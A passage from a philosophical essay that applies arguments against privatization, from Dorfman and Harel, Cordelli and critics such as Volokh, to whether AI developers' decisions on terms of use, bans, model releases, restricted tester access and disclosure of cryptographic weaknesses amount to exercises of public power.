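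The ruling is the best-known court decision that resembles Dorfman and Harel's argument, but most of the justices relied on the company's pursuit of profit, whereas Dorfman and Harel object to charities running prisons too. Volokh criticizes the court's reliance on the profit motive. He argues that former prison officials who care about the work might run the contractor, and that a public guard might care only about his salary. Unless the court had evidence about motives, in his view, it was just assuming that each sector has an essence.

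Procaccia's reasoning fits Dorfman and Harel's argument better because it depends on whom the jailer represents. In *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*, Medina (2010) thinks the outcome can be justified, but that a rule against privatizing "core" governmental powers would have supported it better than inmates' rights did. This suggestion also fits Dorfman and Harel's argument better. Medina reports that two justices saw an unavoidable risk of abuse in the culture of for-profit organizations, and he observes that the court treated this prediction about consequences as an axiom.

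### What privatizing anything may cost

Most services are not inherently public. Managing a forest, for example, is the same service when a company does it. The legal philosopher John Gardner nevertheless thought the early version of the argument was too narrow because it compared public and private providers one function at a time, as Bill Edmundson recounts on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Gardner said that a company might be better at delivering mail and at delivering babies, but that handing over one service after another could still turn democratic oversight into oversight by the rich.

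In *Against privatisation as such* (2016), Dorfman and Harel argue that privatization cuts the link between citizens and decisions, and so erodes political engagement and the shared responsibility that goes with it. When a public agency manages a forest, citizens have some control over the politicians who can intervene in the agency's work. A private contractor has discretion over some decisions. Citizens do not control those decisions, so the decisions are not theirs.

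Anyone has reason to protest against injustice, but people who protest against what their own public agency has done are also objecting to something done in their name, for which they bear some responsibility. When a company does the same thing, they are protesting against someone else. The more a state privatizes, the less its citizens have to answer for together, and a cost-benefit study of trains or tax offices would not measure that loss. This argument is weaker than the one about punishment because it doesn't rule out privatization. A government may accept the loss if it has good enough reasons.

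Volokh thinks the claim about engagement makes sense only as an empirical claim, and that Dorfman and Harel offer no evidence for it. He imagines a country where legislators and voters ignored public prisons for years, but private prisons are so controversial that legislators constantly question the companies' executives and voters follow every scandal. Privatization has not distanced these citizens from their prisons. He also asks what an additional reason to protest adds when people already have a sufficient one.

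This last question seems too quick, since a person can owe an apology or repair for a wrong done in her name that she would not owe for a stranger's wrong. But Volokh is right that philosophy cannot settle how engaged citizens will be. Talia Fisher, in a 2024 review of *Reclaiming the Public*, goes further and argues that privatization might increase self-government. People who choose a private arbitrator agree directly to the norms that will bind them, and small communities allow far more participation than a state does. Her examples depend on consent or active membership, so they offer little support to a company whose decisions bind people who are neither its customers nor its members.

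### How Kantian is the argument?

Dorfman and Harel agree with Kant that political authority is unlike any other kind. Private persons such as employers and parents can have authority over others, but no private person can have political authority. Like Kantians, Dorfman and Harel also deny that public and private bodies are always interchangeable. Volokh calls them Kantian only in this broad sense, and he quotes a footnote in which they say that rejecting Locke's view of legitimation does not commit them to Kant's.

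Dorfman and Harel depart from Kant over the omnilateral will. Kant says that this will is united a priori, meaning that its unity does not depend on what people happen to think. Dorfman and Harel reply that such a will cannot speak in our name, because it may express only a worldview we could have had, whereas an authority has to endorse the worldview we actually have. They add that citizens could still be subject to the officials above them even after private rule ends. Representation is meant to address this too, by making the officials' decisions the citizens' own.

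Dorfman and Harel's argument does not require democracy. They value elections and votes only so far as these bring public decisions into line with citizens' perspectives, and they doubt that majority rule always does so. They say a decision supported by a slim majority can hardly be attributed to everyone else, so some other system might do better.

An AI company that has talked to many millions of people might know more than any parliament about what they value, and could use this opening to claim to speak in their name. The requirement that politicians be able to intervene blocks the claim, but the book's opening account of representation does not obviously explain why that requirement should hold if the company already reflects everyone's views. Thomas Bustamante identified a related weakness in his review for Jotwell. He argued that it is not enough for an official to take the citizens'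 perspective if they cannot hold her to account afterwards and demand changes. In a published reply, Dorfman and Harel agreed that this accountability is essential to legitimate authority. With that addition, knowing public opinion well is clearly not enough to speak for citizens, but the theory also moves closer to democracy than the book suggested.

### Can an official defer to everyone?

Volokh doubts that anyone can act in another person's name in the required sense. If a friend buys you a present and tries her best to choose what you would like, she is still buying it for you rather than in your name. Her choice is not yours unless she picks exactly what you would have picked. The law holds people responsible for what their agents do, but he thinks it does so to compensate victims and improve people's incentives.

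The example may set too strict a standard for authorship. A client whose lawyer settles a case within her instructions has settled it, even if she would have held out for more. But the client chose her lawyer and can dismiss him, and she is only one person. Citizens disagree about abortion, taxes and nearly everything else governments decide, so an official who adopts one citizen's perspective must reject another's.

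Dorfman and Harel anticipate this objection and require only that representation be good enough. It should fit a citizen's overall outlook, even if she loses on particular decisions, and it can rely on agreement about a decision procedure when people disagree about the outcome. Volokh replies that each of these concessions makes it less plausible to call the citizens authors. Fisher shares this doubt, especially about deeply divided societies, and also sees a danger to private autonomy, because a citizen may find it harder to dissociate herself from the state's acts if they are attributed to her.

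If a citizen rejects a law, much of the outlook behind it and the procedure that produced it, officials can still call the law hers by interpreting her deeper values generously enough. But they would then be attributing to her a view that she could have held. This is especially awkward for Dorfman and Harel, who found Kant's omnilateral will inadequate for the same reason. A Kantian can say more simply that this citizen must live under some public authority whether or not its decisions reflect her views.

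### Agencies, judges and juries

Many institutions that seem clearly public keep politicians out on purpose. Dorfman and Harel give the example of an independent committee that enforces campaign finance law and redraws election districts. In the United States, progressives designed bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission to be shielded from popular pressure. These commissions make rules, decide cases and enforce the law, but they are not open to politicians in the way that is supposed to make a practice public.

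Dorfman and Harel still count agencies insulated from politicians as public. They say a polity sometimes judges that experts will serve it better if politicians leave them alone, perhaps because the subject needs long-term thinking or because office politics has become destructive. Letting the experts use their own discretion may then be the best available way of deferring to the general interest. Volokh objects that this makes deference a requirement of legitimacy in some cases but not in others. Since Dorfman and Harel allow "any number of reasons" for insulating an agency, he cannot see what would stop a polity from insulating all its agencies.

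Courts raise the same difficulty. A politician who changed the result of a trial would be acting improperly, though Volokh allows that the legislature's control over statutes might make judges' work open enough to political guidance. Juries are harder to explain because jurors are private people who apply their own sense of what is reasonable. They share no continuing practice with other juries, and a politician who tried to guide them would be guilty of jury tampering. Yet their verdicts can send people to prison, so jurors take part in punishment, the activity that Dorfman and Harel consider most clearly public.

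To defend their theory, Dorfman and Harel could say that a jury system is open to politicians as a whole, even though particular verdicts are not, because a legislature can reform it. But a legislature can also reform or end a system of private prisons, so they need some further difference between a jury or an independent agency and a contractor.

### A mandate or a right

Dorfman and Harel say that an independent agency holds its discretion as a mandate from the polity, whereas a private firm holds its discretion as a right against the polity. The agency has discretion only because this serves the public. If the polity concludes that the agency is using it badly, the polity should take it back by a proper procedure, and the officials have no claim of their own to keep it. The firm received its discretion partly so that it could pursue its own interests and ideals. Within the limits of that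 discretion, the firm may act against the general interest, and the government sometimes has to let it.

Volokh replies by imagining an agency and a contractor that have exactly the same discretion and both refuse to do what the government wants. To overrule the agency, the government has to get a statute amended. With the contractor, it can say that it will not renew and wait for the term to expire, break the contract and pay damages, or, if the contract was written to allow it, cancel at any time without penalty. The contractor may therefore be easier to control than the agency. Nor does a government normally hire a firm to promote the firm's ideals. It gives discretion to contractors and agencies alike because it expects the public to benefit. If the only remaining difference is that the firm is the kind of thing that holds rights, Volokh says, Dorfman and Harel are relying on the formal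 labels that their theory was supposed to replace.

His argument about control is stronger, but the distinction between a mandate and a right also concerns who could complain if the power were taken away. A government that breaks an ordinary contract with a firm owes damages because it has taken something the firm was entitled to. When a legislature abolishes an agency, the commissioners may have claims about their salaries, but none of them can say that the power to regulate was theirs. A developer that controls its model as an owner is in the same position as the firm. It may use its discretion generously, and even announce that it holds the model in trust for humanity, but it keeps a right to refuse when the public's representatives want something else.

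The government can cancel or override Volokh's contract at will, so a firm that signed it would have no right to keep its discretion against the public's wishes. The distinction between mandates and rights therefore does not explain why such a firm should still count as private.

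## Cordelli's conditions for acting in the people's name

Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that a contractor can keep every term of its contract, under a government free to cancel it at any time, and still fail to act for the public. The book is more openly Kantian than Dorfman and Harel's and has a broader target. She argues that when a government outsources enough of its work, private organizations decide what people's rights and duties are. Because the state exists to free people from such unilateral rule, she calls the result a "regression to the state of nature" (quoted in Volokh).

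### Decisions that change entitlements

Icardi (2024), in *The Privatized State: Neo-republicanism and Ideal Theory*, discusses an example from Cordelli's book in which the American government pays "managed care organizations" a set amount to look after patients in publicly funded programs. When two patients have reasonable claims to different treatments and there is money for only one, the organization's choice settles what each patient is entitled to. In a small way it is making law, although the government hired it only to provide a service. In Cordelli's lecture slides, *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, prison officers are in a similar position because the rules they apply come more from life inside the prison than from the legislature.

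Dorfman and Harel have to defend their inherently public goods one at a time, and Cordelli objects that this method rules out very few privatizations. Her own test is whether someone has discretion to decide what citizens' rights and duties are. A job counselor who decides which claimants get help has this discretion, though few people would call job counseling inherently public. Cordelli's chapter *The Wrong of Privatization* (2021) applies the argument to nonprofits and to work that involves no direct use of force.

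The test allows some privatization. Ontario's government once spent over $30 million bringing MRI scanners in private clinics back into the public system. In *Debating privatization*, the philosopher Joseph Heath says he thinks this achieved nothing, since public insurance could pay for the scans no matter who owned the machines. He believes Kantian arguments are valid for a few core state operations but help little with the privatizations people actually argue about.

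Cordelli can agree with him about the scanners. If public rules settle who gets a scan and how soon, the owner doesn't decide what anyone is entitled to. If the clinic's staff decide whose case is urgent, they partly decide what patients are entitled to, but so does almost every doctor in a publicly funded system. It isn't obvious when ordinary clinical judgment becomes lawmaking.

In *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, Maffettone (2024) imagines a government that lets benefit claimants choose which of twenty competing firms assesses their eligibility. He suspects that claimants would have more power under this arrangement than if the government assessed them itself, and says that they care about getting a quick and fair decision, regardless of who makes it. In *The Privatized State: A Reply to My Critics*, Cordelli (2024) compares these claimants to a person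 who lives on charity. Having ten benefactors instead of one makes it easier for her to escape a bad one, but she still depends on the choices of private people who are not accountable for them. Cordelli says this reply works only if private firms cannot make such decisions in a public way.

### The four conditions

According to Ripstein, whether an official is acting within her mandate depends on what she does, not on her attitude. Cordelli calls this the mandate view and offers a counterexample. Some lawmakers have a mandate from the voters to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs, but they don't intend to pass it. Then a group of wealthy donors promises them future benefits for passing a law that happens to be identical. They pass it and it creates the jobs, but the donors go back on their promise. Cordelli thinks the lawmakers were carrying out the donors' will, even though the voters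 got exactly what they asked for and no bribe was paid.

Requiring officials to aim to fulfill their mandate would not repair the mandate view. A foreign spy with a government job may have that aim, since doing the job well is the best way to avoid discovery, yet she hardly represents the public she is spying on. A stricter rule, requiring officials to share the public's reasons for wanting the job done, would exclude a clerk who works only for the paycheck, and Cordelli thinks such a clerk represents the public well enough. The public didn't create the job so that the clerk could be paid, but wanting the money is compatible with the job, while serving a foreign power is not.

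In the book, as Volokh sets it out, Cordelli settles on four conditions. An agent does something in the name of a principal, meaning the person or people she acts for, if and only if:

1. The principal validly gave her the authority to do it.
2. She does it intentionally.
3. She does it for reasons that acting under this authority does not exclude.
4. It falls within the domain of that authority, on a reasonable interpretation of how the principal understood the domain at the time, or the principal reviews or ratifies it afterwards.

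The third and most distinctive condition rests on Cordelli's idea that a role can require the person in it to disregard some considerations entirely, rather than weigh them. An examiner who likes a student, for example, should not balance this against the faults in his essay. Private considerations may still limit how much work someone does. In one of Cordelli's examples, a lawyer who spends fewer hours on a case because she loves tennis still defends her client in his name. But if she chose between two lines of defense based on which would do more for her firm's reputation, she would no longer be acting for him alone.

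Dorfman and Harel require deference, whereas Cordelli looks at the agent's own reasons. This seems to make us depend on officials' goodwill, because a law is ours only if the officials behind it reasoned properly. Cordelli replies that officials should get their habits of reasoning from an impersonal "bureaucratic ethos" that the institution maintains. Citizens cannot observe how officials reason, but they can check whether officials have protected tenure and duties of loyalty, and whether there are limits on lobbying and campaign money.

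Icardi prefers to judge the process by which officials make a decision rather than their motives. Someone who agrees with her could say that the only thing wrong was that the donors' promise broke the rules. Cordelli answers that the law would have been just as private if the lawmakers had acted on the donors' wishes without any promise. Cordelli may be right about whose will the lawmakers were carrying out, but it is less clear that citizens are less free under this law than under an identical one passed for better reasons. And if tenure and duties of loyalty are good enough evidence that an official reasons properly, they should presumably count in a contractor's favor too.

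### WorkOpts

Cordelli's main example is WorkOpts, a firm that contracted with American states to deliver welfare services. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 welfare recipients a year, including some who were "hard to place", and to put at least 10 percent of them, or 120 people, into jobs. The managers also had duties to shareholders, and the parent company required a profit of 8 percent.

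To meet both demands, the managers drastically cut the time caseworkers could spend on each recipient and shifted their attention to people who were easy to employ. Patrick (2023), in *Chiara Cordelli, "The Privatized State"*, a review of the book, adds that the firm favored low-quality jobs because it could arrange them faster. WorkOpts met its contractual targets and made its profit, but none of the hard-to-place recipients found a job.

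The contract allowed this because it fixed how many people had to find work but not which people. A public agency with the same budget might also have started with the easy cases, perhaps to help as many people as possible. Cordelli can accept this because she objects to the managers' reasons for choosing them.

The managers acted intentionally, and we can assume for now that the contract gave them valid authority. But they fail the third condition, because they preferred one reading of the contract for the 8 percent it would produce, and a company's profit is not a reason for an agent of government. Cordelli thinks the public could not authorize the firm to pursue profit while doing public work. Citizens can reasonably reject coercion for any purpose except justice, so the state has no right to pursue other purposes, and it cannot transfer a right it doesn't have.

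The managers also fail the fourth condition. The state wanted efficiency as a means to something else, but a company built around efficiency and profit came to treat efficiency as a goal in itself. The managers therefore understood the job differently from the government that gave it to them, and people who share a company's culture may find this difference hard to notice.

Cordelli's tennis-playing lawyer makes the example less clear-cut. Cutting the hours for each recipient looks rather like the lawyer leaving early for a match. Choosing whom to help by what it will cost the company is more like choosing a defense for the sake of the firm's reputation. So the best evidence against WorkOpts is its shift to easy cases. A firm that took a fixed fee and never let money affect whom it helped might meet Cordelli's conditions, because its managers would resemble the clerk who works for her paycheck.

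Cordelli would resist this suggestion. A public office is created by an act of public entrustment and has only public purposes. A firm exists before it signs the contract, promises the state only that it will do the contracted work, and still has obligations to other people. A charity also has its own mission. The conflict is therefore always present, even when no particular decision reveals it. Cordelli does not apply this argument to AI companies, but it is easy to do so. A developer that assessed benefit claims for a government would fail the third condition if it settled doubtful cases in whatever way made its model look more accurate.

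### What a people may not give away

For Cordelli, a contract may fail to give valid authority even if a legislature has approved it. In a passage that Patrick quotes, she argues that citizens as a body "lack the moral authority to abdicate their ability to rule themselves democratically", so their government cannot do it for them. She bases this on Kant's idea of rightful honor, which requires people to resist becoming mere means to others' ends. She infers that a people could not validly vote for a constitution that gave them a dictator. Some other Kantians do not accept the link with democracy. Harel's *The Kantian case against democracy* (2023) treats it as contingent.

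Cordelli argues that large-scale outsourcing gradually gives away self-rule, even though hiring a contractor is far from electing a dictator. Governments often outsource work because they lack the skills to do it. The skilled people they do have then leave for better pay, and those who remain get out of practice. Eventually governments struggle to choose competent contractors or judge their work, and they have to hire other contractors to monitor them.

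The public also becomes less vigilant. Like Dorfman and Harel, Cordelli expects privatization to weaken people's interest in politics, and she adds that people who deal only with a company may not realize they are using a government program. Private organizations can resist scrutiny because, unlike government offices, they have a claim to run their own affairs. Political influence becomes more unequal because firms that depend on public contracts have an incentive to spend heavily on politics, while an official who manages a large public budget is not allowed to use it to buy influence.

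Cordelli stresses that these are problems of scale. Any one contract may be harmless, but past some threshold each further contract may be wrong, whatever the service. She therefore rejects Heath's proposal to judge each privatization on its own merits, mainly by its efficiency, because anyone who did so would miss the cumulative effect.

Volokh doubts that a government must be able to do a job in order to supervise it. He says he can tell whether house painters have done well without being able to paint a house. He notes that Cordelli herself makes a similar argument when she defends giving ordinary citizens a say over regulations. She argues that someone can see that a history syllabus is biased without being able to design a good one. Volokh adds that government agencies and public-employee unions also lobby for their own interests.

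But an advanced AI model is much harder to inspect than a painted wall, and the inspectors may need many of the same skills as the people who built it. If a government gets both its safety tests and the staff who understand them from the companies it is testing, it is caught in the circle that Cordelli describes. However, Cordelli is writing about states that lose abilities they once had, and most governments never had the ability to build such models. They may be at fault for not acquiring the expertise, but her principle against abdication does not clearly cover that failure.

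### Making law together

Cordelli has a further argument that applies even to a charity that takes no profit, reads its instructions exactly as the government meant them, and leaves the government's own expertise intact. She holds that a community can make law only by acting together, much as even a skilled tennis player can't play doubles alone.

Citizens of a democracy share some commitments, but these are too general to settle the rules for a housing benefit. Legislators have to make them more specific. On Cordelli's account, they do this in everyone's name only if they are trying to agree on a reasonable version of citizens' existing commitments. Each legislator may begin with what her own voters want, but she must be willing to revise her view in response to the other legislators. She must also support their part in this work, or at least not undermine it. Statutes leave gaps, so administrators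 continue the work. Formal procedures, such as those in the US Administrative Procedure Act, keep them in contact with elected politicians and the public.

Private providers often work outside these procedures. They have several goals, and their staff have learned the habits of a different kind of organization. Cordelli concludes that their decisions are often not acts of lawmaking, because the community has not made them together.

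This argument seems to work better than the one about excluded reasons when an organization has excellent motives. The charity's staff might think only about the people they serve and still write the rules by themselves, with no legislator or official in a position to answer them. Many legislatures don't work the way Cordelli describes either, and Volokh calls her picture of democracy ambitious, "to put it mildly".

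### Concepts and evidence

Volokh asks whether Cordelli's claims are about what private organizations are or about how they usually behave, since a better contract might cure bad behavior. Cordelli's wording supports both readings. She says that only "a complex set of empirical facts" can show how privatization undermines self-rule, and that private actors "often" fail to act in the government's name. She also cites evidence that public servants are more motivated to serve the community. But elsewhere she calls the failure endemic to private actors, even properly constituted ones.

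Cordelli's four conditions are an analysis of what it means to act in someone's name, so evidence about contractors could not refute them. The law allows a firm, but not a public office, to have purposes of its own. Evidence is needed to establish whether those purposes distort a particular firm's decisions, and whether outsourcing makes governments less competent or citizens less watchful. Cordelli can therefore show that private organizations are exposed to a kind of failure that is not built into public offices, but she would need evidence to show that a given contractor has failed.

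Cordelli sometimes seems to close this gap by definition. In her view, private actors who worked only for public purposes and entirely within public procedures would no longer be private in the relevant sense. Private actors then always fail her conditions, but only because any that met them would stop counting as private. Volokh objects that most people would still call such a firm private and would take her argument as advice on how to write its contract.

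In *Is the privatization of state functions always, and only intrinsically, wrong?*, Herzog (2021) admires Cordelli's book but is not fully convinced that private institutions always fail to realize the omnilateral will. She also doubts that this failure is always the main thing wrong with privatization, since many real cases are wrong for several reasons at once. WorkOpts illustrates her point because it abandoned the people who most needed help, which would also have been bad if civil servants had done it.

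A better test of Cordelli's theory would be a case in which WorkOpts discovered that it could make its 8 percent by helping the hardest cases, and then helped them all. Cordelli would have to say that its managers still failed to act in the public's name, much as she says of the lawmakers and their donors. Many readers will find that conclusion harder to accept, or will at least think the failure matters less. The failure might also be less common in other kinds of organization. *Elements for a normative theory of privatization* (2023) suggests that companies with owners other than ordinary shareholders may serve public interests more easily.

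### Officials have discretion too

Herzog also worries that few officials could meet Cordelli's standard, which requires civil servants to follow the democratic will unerringly while using their discretion wisely. Herzog, whom Icardi quotes, thinks that people capable of this "seem rare exceptions". *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2022) also objects to Cordelli's view that private actors are free to choose their own purposes and officials are not. It argues that in practice officials and contractors who act for the state do not differ so starkly, and that it would be better for officials to have more of this freedom than Cordelli allows and for contractors to have less.

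Volokh thinks Cordelli is too generous to civil servants when she compares them with the WorkOpts managers. When she discusses civil servants' mixed goals, she has in mind choices between respectable aims, such as giving each claimant personal attention and saving public money. But some civil servants are lazy, and some enjoy having power over claimants. A citizen could no more accept these motives as reasons than she could accept an 8 percent profit. Cordelli can point to a real difference, though it may not comfort the claimant. A civil servant who bullies people is betraying his office, whereas the WorkOpts managers were doing what their company hired them to do.

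Cordelli agrees that officials' discretion is a problem, and proposes to share some of that discretion with citizens. Officials would still draft regulations, and there would be public hearings. A jury of citizens chosen by lot could then veto a regulation that ignored important considerations raised at the hearings. Maffettone, who lives in southern Italy, is not sure he wants his fellow citizens overseeing the bureaucracy, because they might make his life much worse. Cordelli answers that we would reject an enlightened dictator even if he made better laws than a democracy, because we refuse to live under an alien will. She argues that we should refuse this in the application of laws as well.

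Anna Stilz, in *Kantian democracy and public administration*, thinks Cordelli should go further and be open to eventually abolishing bureaucracy, with ordinary citizens taking over more of the work. Volokh doubts that even the juries are consistent with Cordelli's theory. Cordelli says elsewhere that rulers chosen by lot would not truly represent the people, so Volokh asks why a jury's veto is not another unilateral decision. Cordelli could answer that the jurors only block rules and never write them, but a veto also affects people's entitlements because it keeps the old rule in force.

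By Cordelli's third condition, a jury of citizens would not have enabled WorkOpts's managers to act in the public's name, even if such juries can help make an official's discretion public. A jury could have stopped the company from neglecting the hard-to-place recipients, but the managers would then have drawn up another plan, again with the 8 percent in mind.

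## Which decisions of AI developers are exercises of public power

Arguments against privatization concern functions that a state hands over, so it isn't obvious that they apply to AI developers, who mostly built their power without such a handover. American states hired WorkOpts to run welfare services, so Cordelli could ask whether its managers were carrying out the states' will or their own. No state hired Anthropic or OpenAI to build their models, and no government department did this work before them.

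### Power that nobody handed over

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. The machine learning behind systems such as ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked, although governments had never decided to privatize this research.

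Much of what Dorfman and Harel and Cordelli say does not fit this history, because they ask whether a contractor defers to the polity, or acts for the right reasons under a valid mandate. A company that sells a chatbot is nobody's agent and never offered to act in the public's name, so it would be odd to accuse it of failing to do so. Ripstein's argument applies more easily because it concerns what a private will cannot do, however the person gained power. Someone who gains control by his own efforts has no more standing to bind strangers than a contractor does, and may have less, since the contractor can at least cite a statute.

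AI developers do owe some of their powers to public law, though. A company is a legal person, which owns property and owes debts separately from the people who run it. If it injures somebody and cannot pay, the victim usually cannot take its shareholders' houses. Only public law can arrange this, because a contract among private people could not take away a stranger's claims. A Kantian should therefore want a public justification for companies, which let some people act with extra powers and less liability than everyone else. Kant wrote about universities, churches and charitable foundations, and lived before anyone could set up a company by filing some forms. However, bakeries are created under the same law as AI developers, and becoming a company does not authorize either to rule anyone.

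The East India Company did rule people. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade, but by the 1770s it was collecting taxes in Bengal, running courts and commanding an army. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant complained that Europe's commercial states treated visiting a foreign land as the same thing as conquering it, and he thought their trading companies were about to collapse.

*Silicon Sovereigns* compares the power of today's technology giants with that of the East India Company, and suggests that the giants' cultural and political influence may be greater. Dorfman and Harel say that the Company had sovereign rights "that no business corporation today can possibly claim". Both can be right, because a company can have influence without claiming authority. The East India Company claimed authority when it taxed a farmer in Bengal, since it told him that he owed it money although he had never dealt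 with it. An AI developer can affect far more people than the Company did without telling any of them that they owe it anything.

### A test for public power

These philosophers' arguments suggest a test for AI developers, though none of them offers one. The first step is to determine whether a developer claims to change the entitlements of people who never agreed to its decision, or changes only their circumstances. A decision that changes only their circumstances is private, even if it harms them severely.

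Someone who claims to change strangers' entitlements may still be making a private decision if a public rule authorizes it, as with the woman's claim to the unowned field. The test therefore also includes whether the decision uses a power that the law gives to private people generally, such as the power to buy things or make contracts. If someone claims to change strangers' entitlements without using such a power, the decision is an exercise of public power, and anyone who makes it without a public mandate is a usurper.

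It matters whether the decision-maker claims to change people's entitlements. A robber who takes a traveler's purse leaves the traveler worse off but doesn't claim to change what anyone is entitled to. If the robber calls the money a toll and says that every traveler owes it, he has started to act like a government. A company can also exercise public power without announcing it, as managed care organizations do in Cordelli's account.

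The test does not cover everything that public institutions do. Dorfman and Harel mention public decisions that don't change anyone's rights or duties, such as naming a national holiday or affirming the principle of free speech. A company that claimed to do such things on behalf of the whole nation would pass the test, but Dorfman and Harel would still have reason to object. This may not matter much for AI developers, because a company that condemns something or writes values for its model usually speaks for itself, and others remain free to disagree.

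### Terms of use, bans and unreleased models

Setting terms of use and banning users are matters of private right. People who sign up for an AI service accept its terms, usually without reading them, and a company that bans a user for breaking those terms ends a contract. The user may lose a tool that his work depends on, and he may have a claim in court if the ban broke the company's own promises or consumer law. But nobody outside the contract acquires a new duty, and the user remains free to do elsewhere whatever the law allows.

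This holds only while the terms bind just the company and its customers. Suppose a clause forbids customers to pass the model's answers to a rival developer. A customer who does so breaks his contract, but the rival never signed it. The company might have a claim against the rival under copyright or some other public law. But if it said that its own terms bound the rival, it would be claiming to legislate.

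A government can also turn a company's ban on a user into an exercise of public power, even if the company words it exactly like its other bans. If a benefits office accepted claims only through one company's chatbot, the company would decide, by banning users, who could collect money the law entitles them to.

Restrictions on what a model will do are much like terms of use. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). A university cryptographer may find a model's refusal maddening, but she is still free to do the same research with a pencil, her own computer or somebody else's model, so the refusal changes her circumstances but not her rights.

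Withholding a model altogether is even more clearly not an exercise of public power. Nobody has a right to use a model that its developer has never released, just as the disappointed collectors had no right to Simmons's rare stamp. If the model could help to cure a disease, the company might have a strong moral duty to release it. The company would behave badly if it ignored this duty, but it would not be governing the patients.

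VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If government officials forbid a release, that is the clearest exercise of public power among these examples, because the developer may no longer do something it could lawfully do before. On Ripstein's account, it is an act of the state only if the law gave those officials the power to do it. VandeHei names no such law, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A Kantian should dislike the secrecy even if every decision was wise, because people outside the agency cannot tell whether officials are following a hidden rule or making their own choices.

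### Choosing who gets dangerous abilities

OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model broadly. It said the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A security firm that OpenAI leaves off its list may lose business to a firm on it. By the test, this is a change of circumstances. Unlike a licensing scheme, which it resembles, the list doesn't lift any legal prohibition, so a listed tester who used Astra to break into a bank would commit the same crime as anyone else.

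The people with a better complaint are those who might be attacked by a dishonest tester, or by a thief who had stolen an honest tester's password. Anyone who hands out a dangerous tool exposes strangers to some risk, but strangers have to accept some risk from one another, or nobody could drive a car. How much they must accept depends on where one person's rights end and another's begin. Ripstein's neighbors needed a court to settle a similar question about their boundary. If no law specifies how dangerous a model may be before its developer must restrict it, or who counts as trustworthy, the developer has to decide these questions itself, and everyone else has to live with its decisions.

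The case is therefore unclear. OpenAI does not tell hospitals that they have a duty to accept the risk, and a hospital that suffered an attack could sue the company for carelessness. But a court would hear the suit only after the damage, and until then the company's judgment largely takes the place of a public rule. A legislature could remove the doubt by setting a standard, which the company would have to follow like any other owner of something dangerous. But a law that made it a crime to test a power grid's defenses without being on a company's list would make matters worse, because that company would then be deciding what other people may do.

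### The weaknesses in cryptography

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which governments want people to adopt because quantum computers should not be able to break them. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

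The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move to the newer standards faster, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre's chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

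Private talks between the companies and the government had begun in the summer. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

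The test does not give the same result for every decision involved. Looking for the weaknesses was a matter of private right, because anyone may do mathematics and the discovery did not change how much money a bank's customers owned.

The companies were also within their rights to keep the methods secret. Publishing them would have been harder to defend as a purely private choice, because they concerned algorithms people already relied on. As with Astra's release, a private company would have decided how much danger strangers had to bear. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing those attacks put few people at risk because neither affected any system in use.

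The timing of the disclosure is an unclear case for a similar reason. For months, people went on using cryptography that a few insiders knew to be weaker than everyone else thought. The law requires carmakers to report safety defects and recall the cars, but it gives much less guidance on whether, and how soon, someone who discovers a flaw in mathematics must warn the people affected. The companies involved a public body in the decision, so they did not simply decide for everyone, but the joint statement describes a consultation without specifying who made the final decision.

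If the request for a pause was only a request, it was not an exercise of public power, because it created no duty to comply. The government left private companies to decide whether research it considered dangerous would continue, whereas an order backed by statute would have taken that decision away from them. The reported practice of rejecting models blurs the distinction between a request and an order, because a company cannot easily refuse a request from an agency that can hold up its next product.

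The companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, which they may do as owners. They also support the government's call for others to hurry, but this is only advice, like a mechanic's opinion of a car's brakes. They would have claimed public power if they had told everyone else to stop studying the weaknesses, which they did not do.

### Dependence without a change in rights

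So the test classes most of these decisions as private or unclear. Since some of them affect nearly everyone who uses the internet, this result is a reason to doubt the test.

The philosopher Seth Lazar has developed the best case for suspicion in his work on algorithmic power, including *Governing the Algorithmic City*. For Lazar, someone has power if they can affect other people's interests, shape their options, or influence what they believe and want. Companies whose algorithms stand between people, for example by ranking what they read or matching buyers with sellers, can do all of this without issuing a command. Lazar thinks that such power needs a justification, and that good results are not enough because it also matters who holds the power and how they use it.

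Suppose most people in a city ask the same AI model to find them a plumber, and its developer changes how the model picks one. The model used to recommend one good plumber first and now never recommends her. She has lost no right, since she never had a right to anyone's business. Her case differs from that of Ripstein's shopkeeper, to whom a Kantian might compare her, because he lost his customers through many people's separate choices, while one company's decision ruined her. Every other plumber in the city now has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

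Even a kind master claims a right to command his slave, but the developer claims no right to command the plumbers, so it would go too far to reply that the plumbers are unfree in the way that such a slave is. If Kantians want to take Lazar's objection seriously, they need an account of how people can become subject to someone else's choice when everyone stays within their rights.

### Ripstein on public roads

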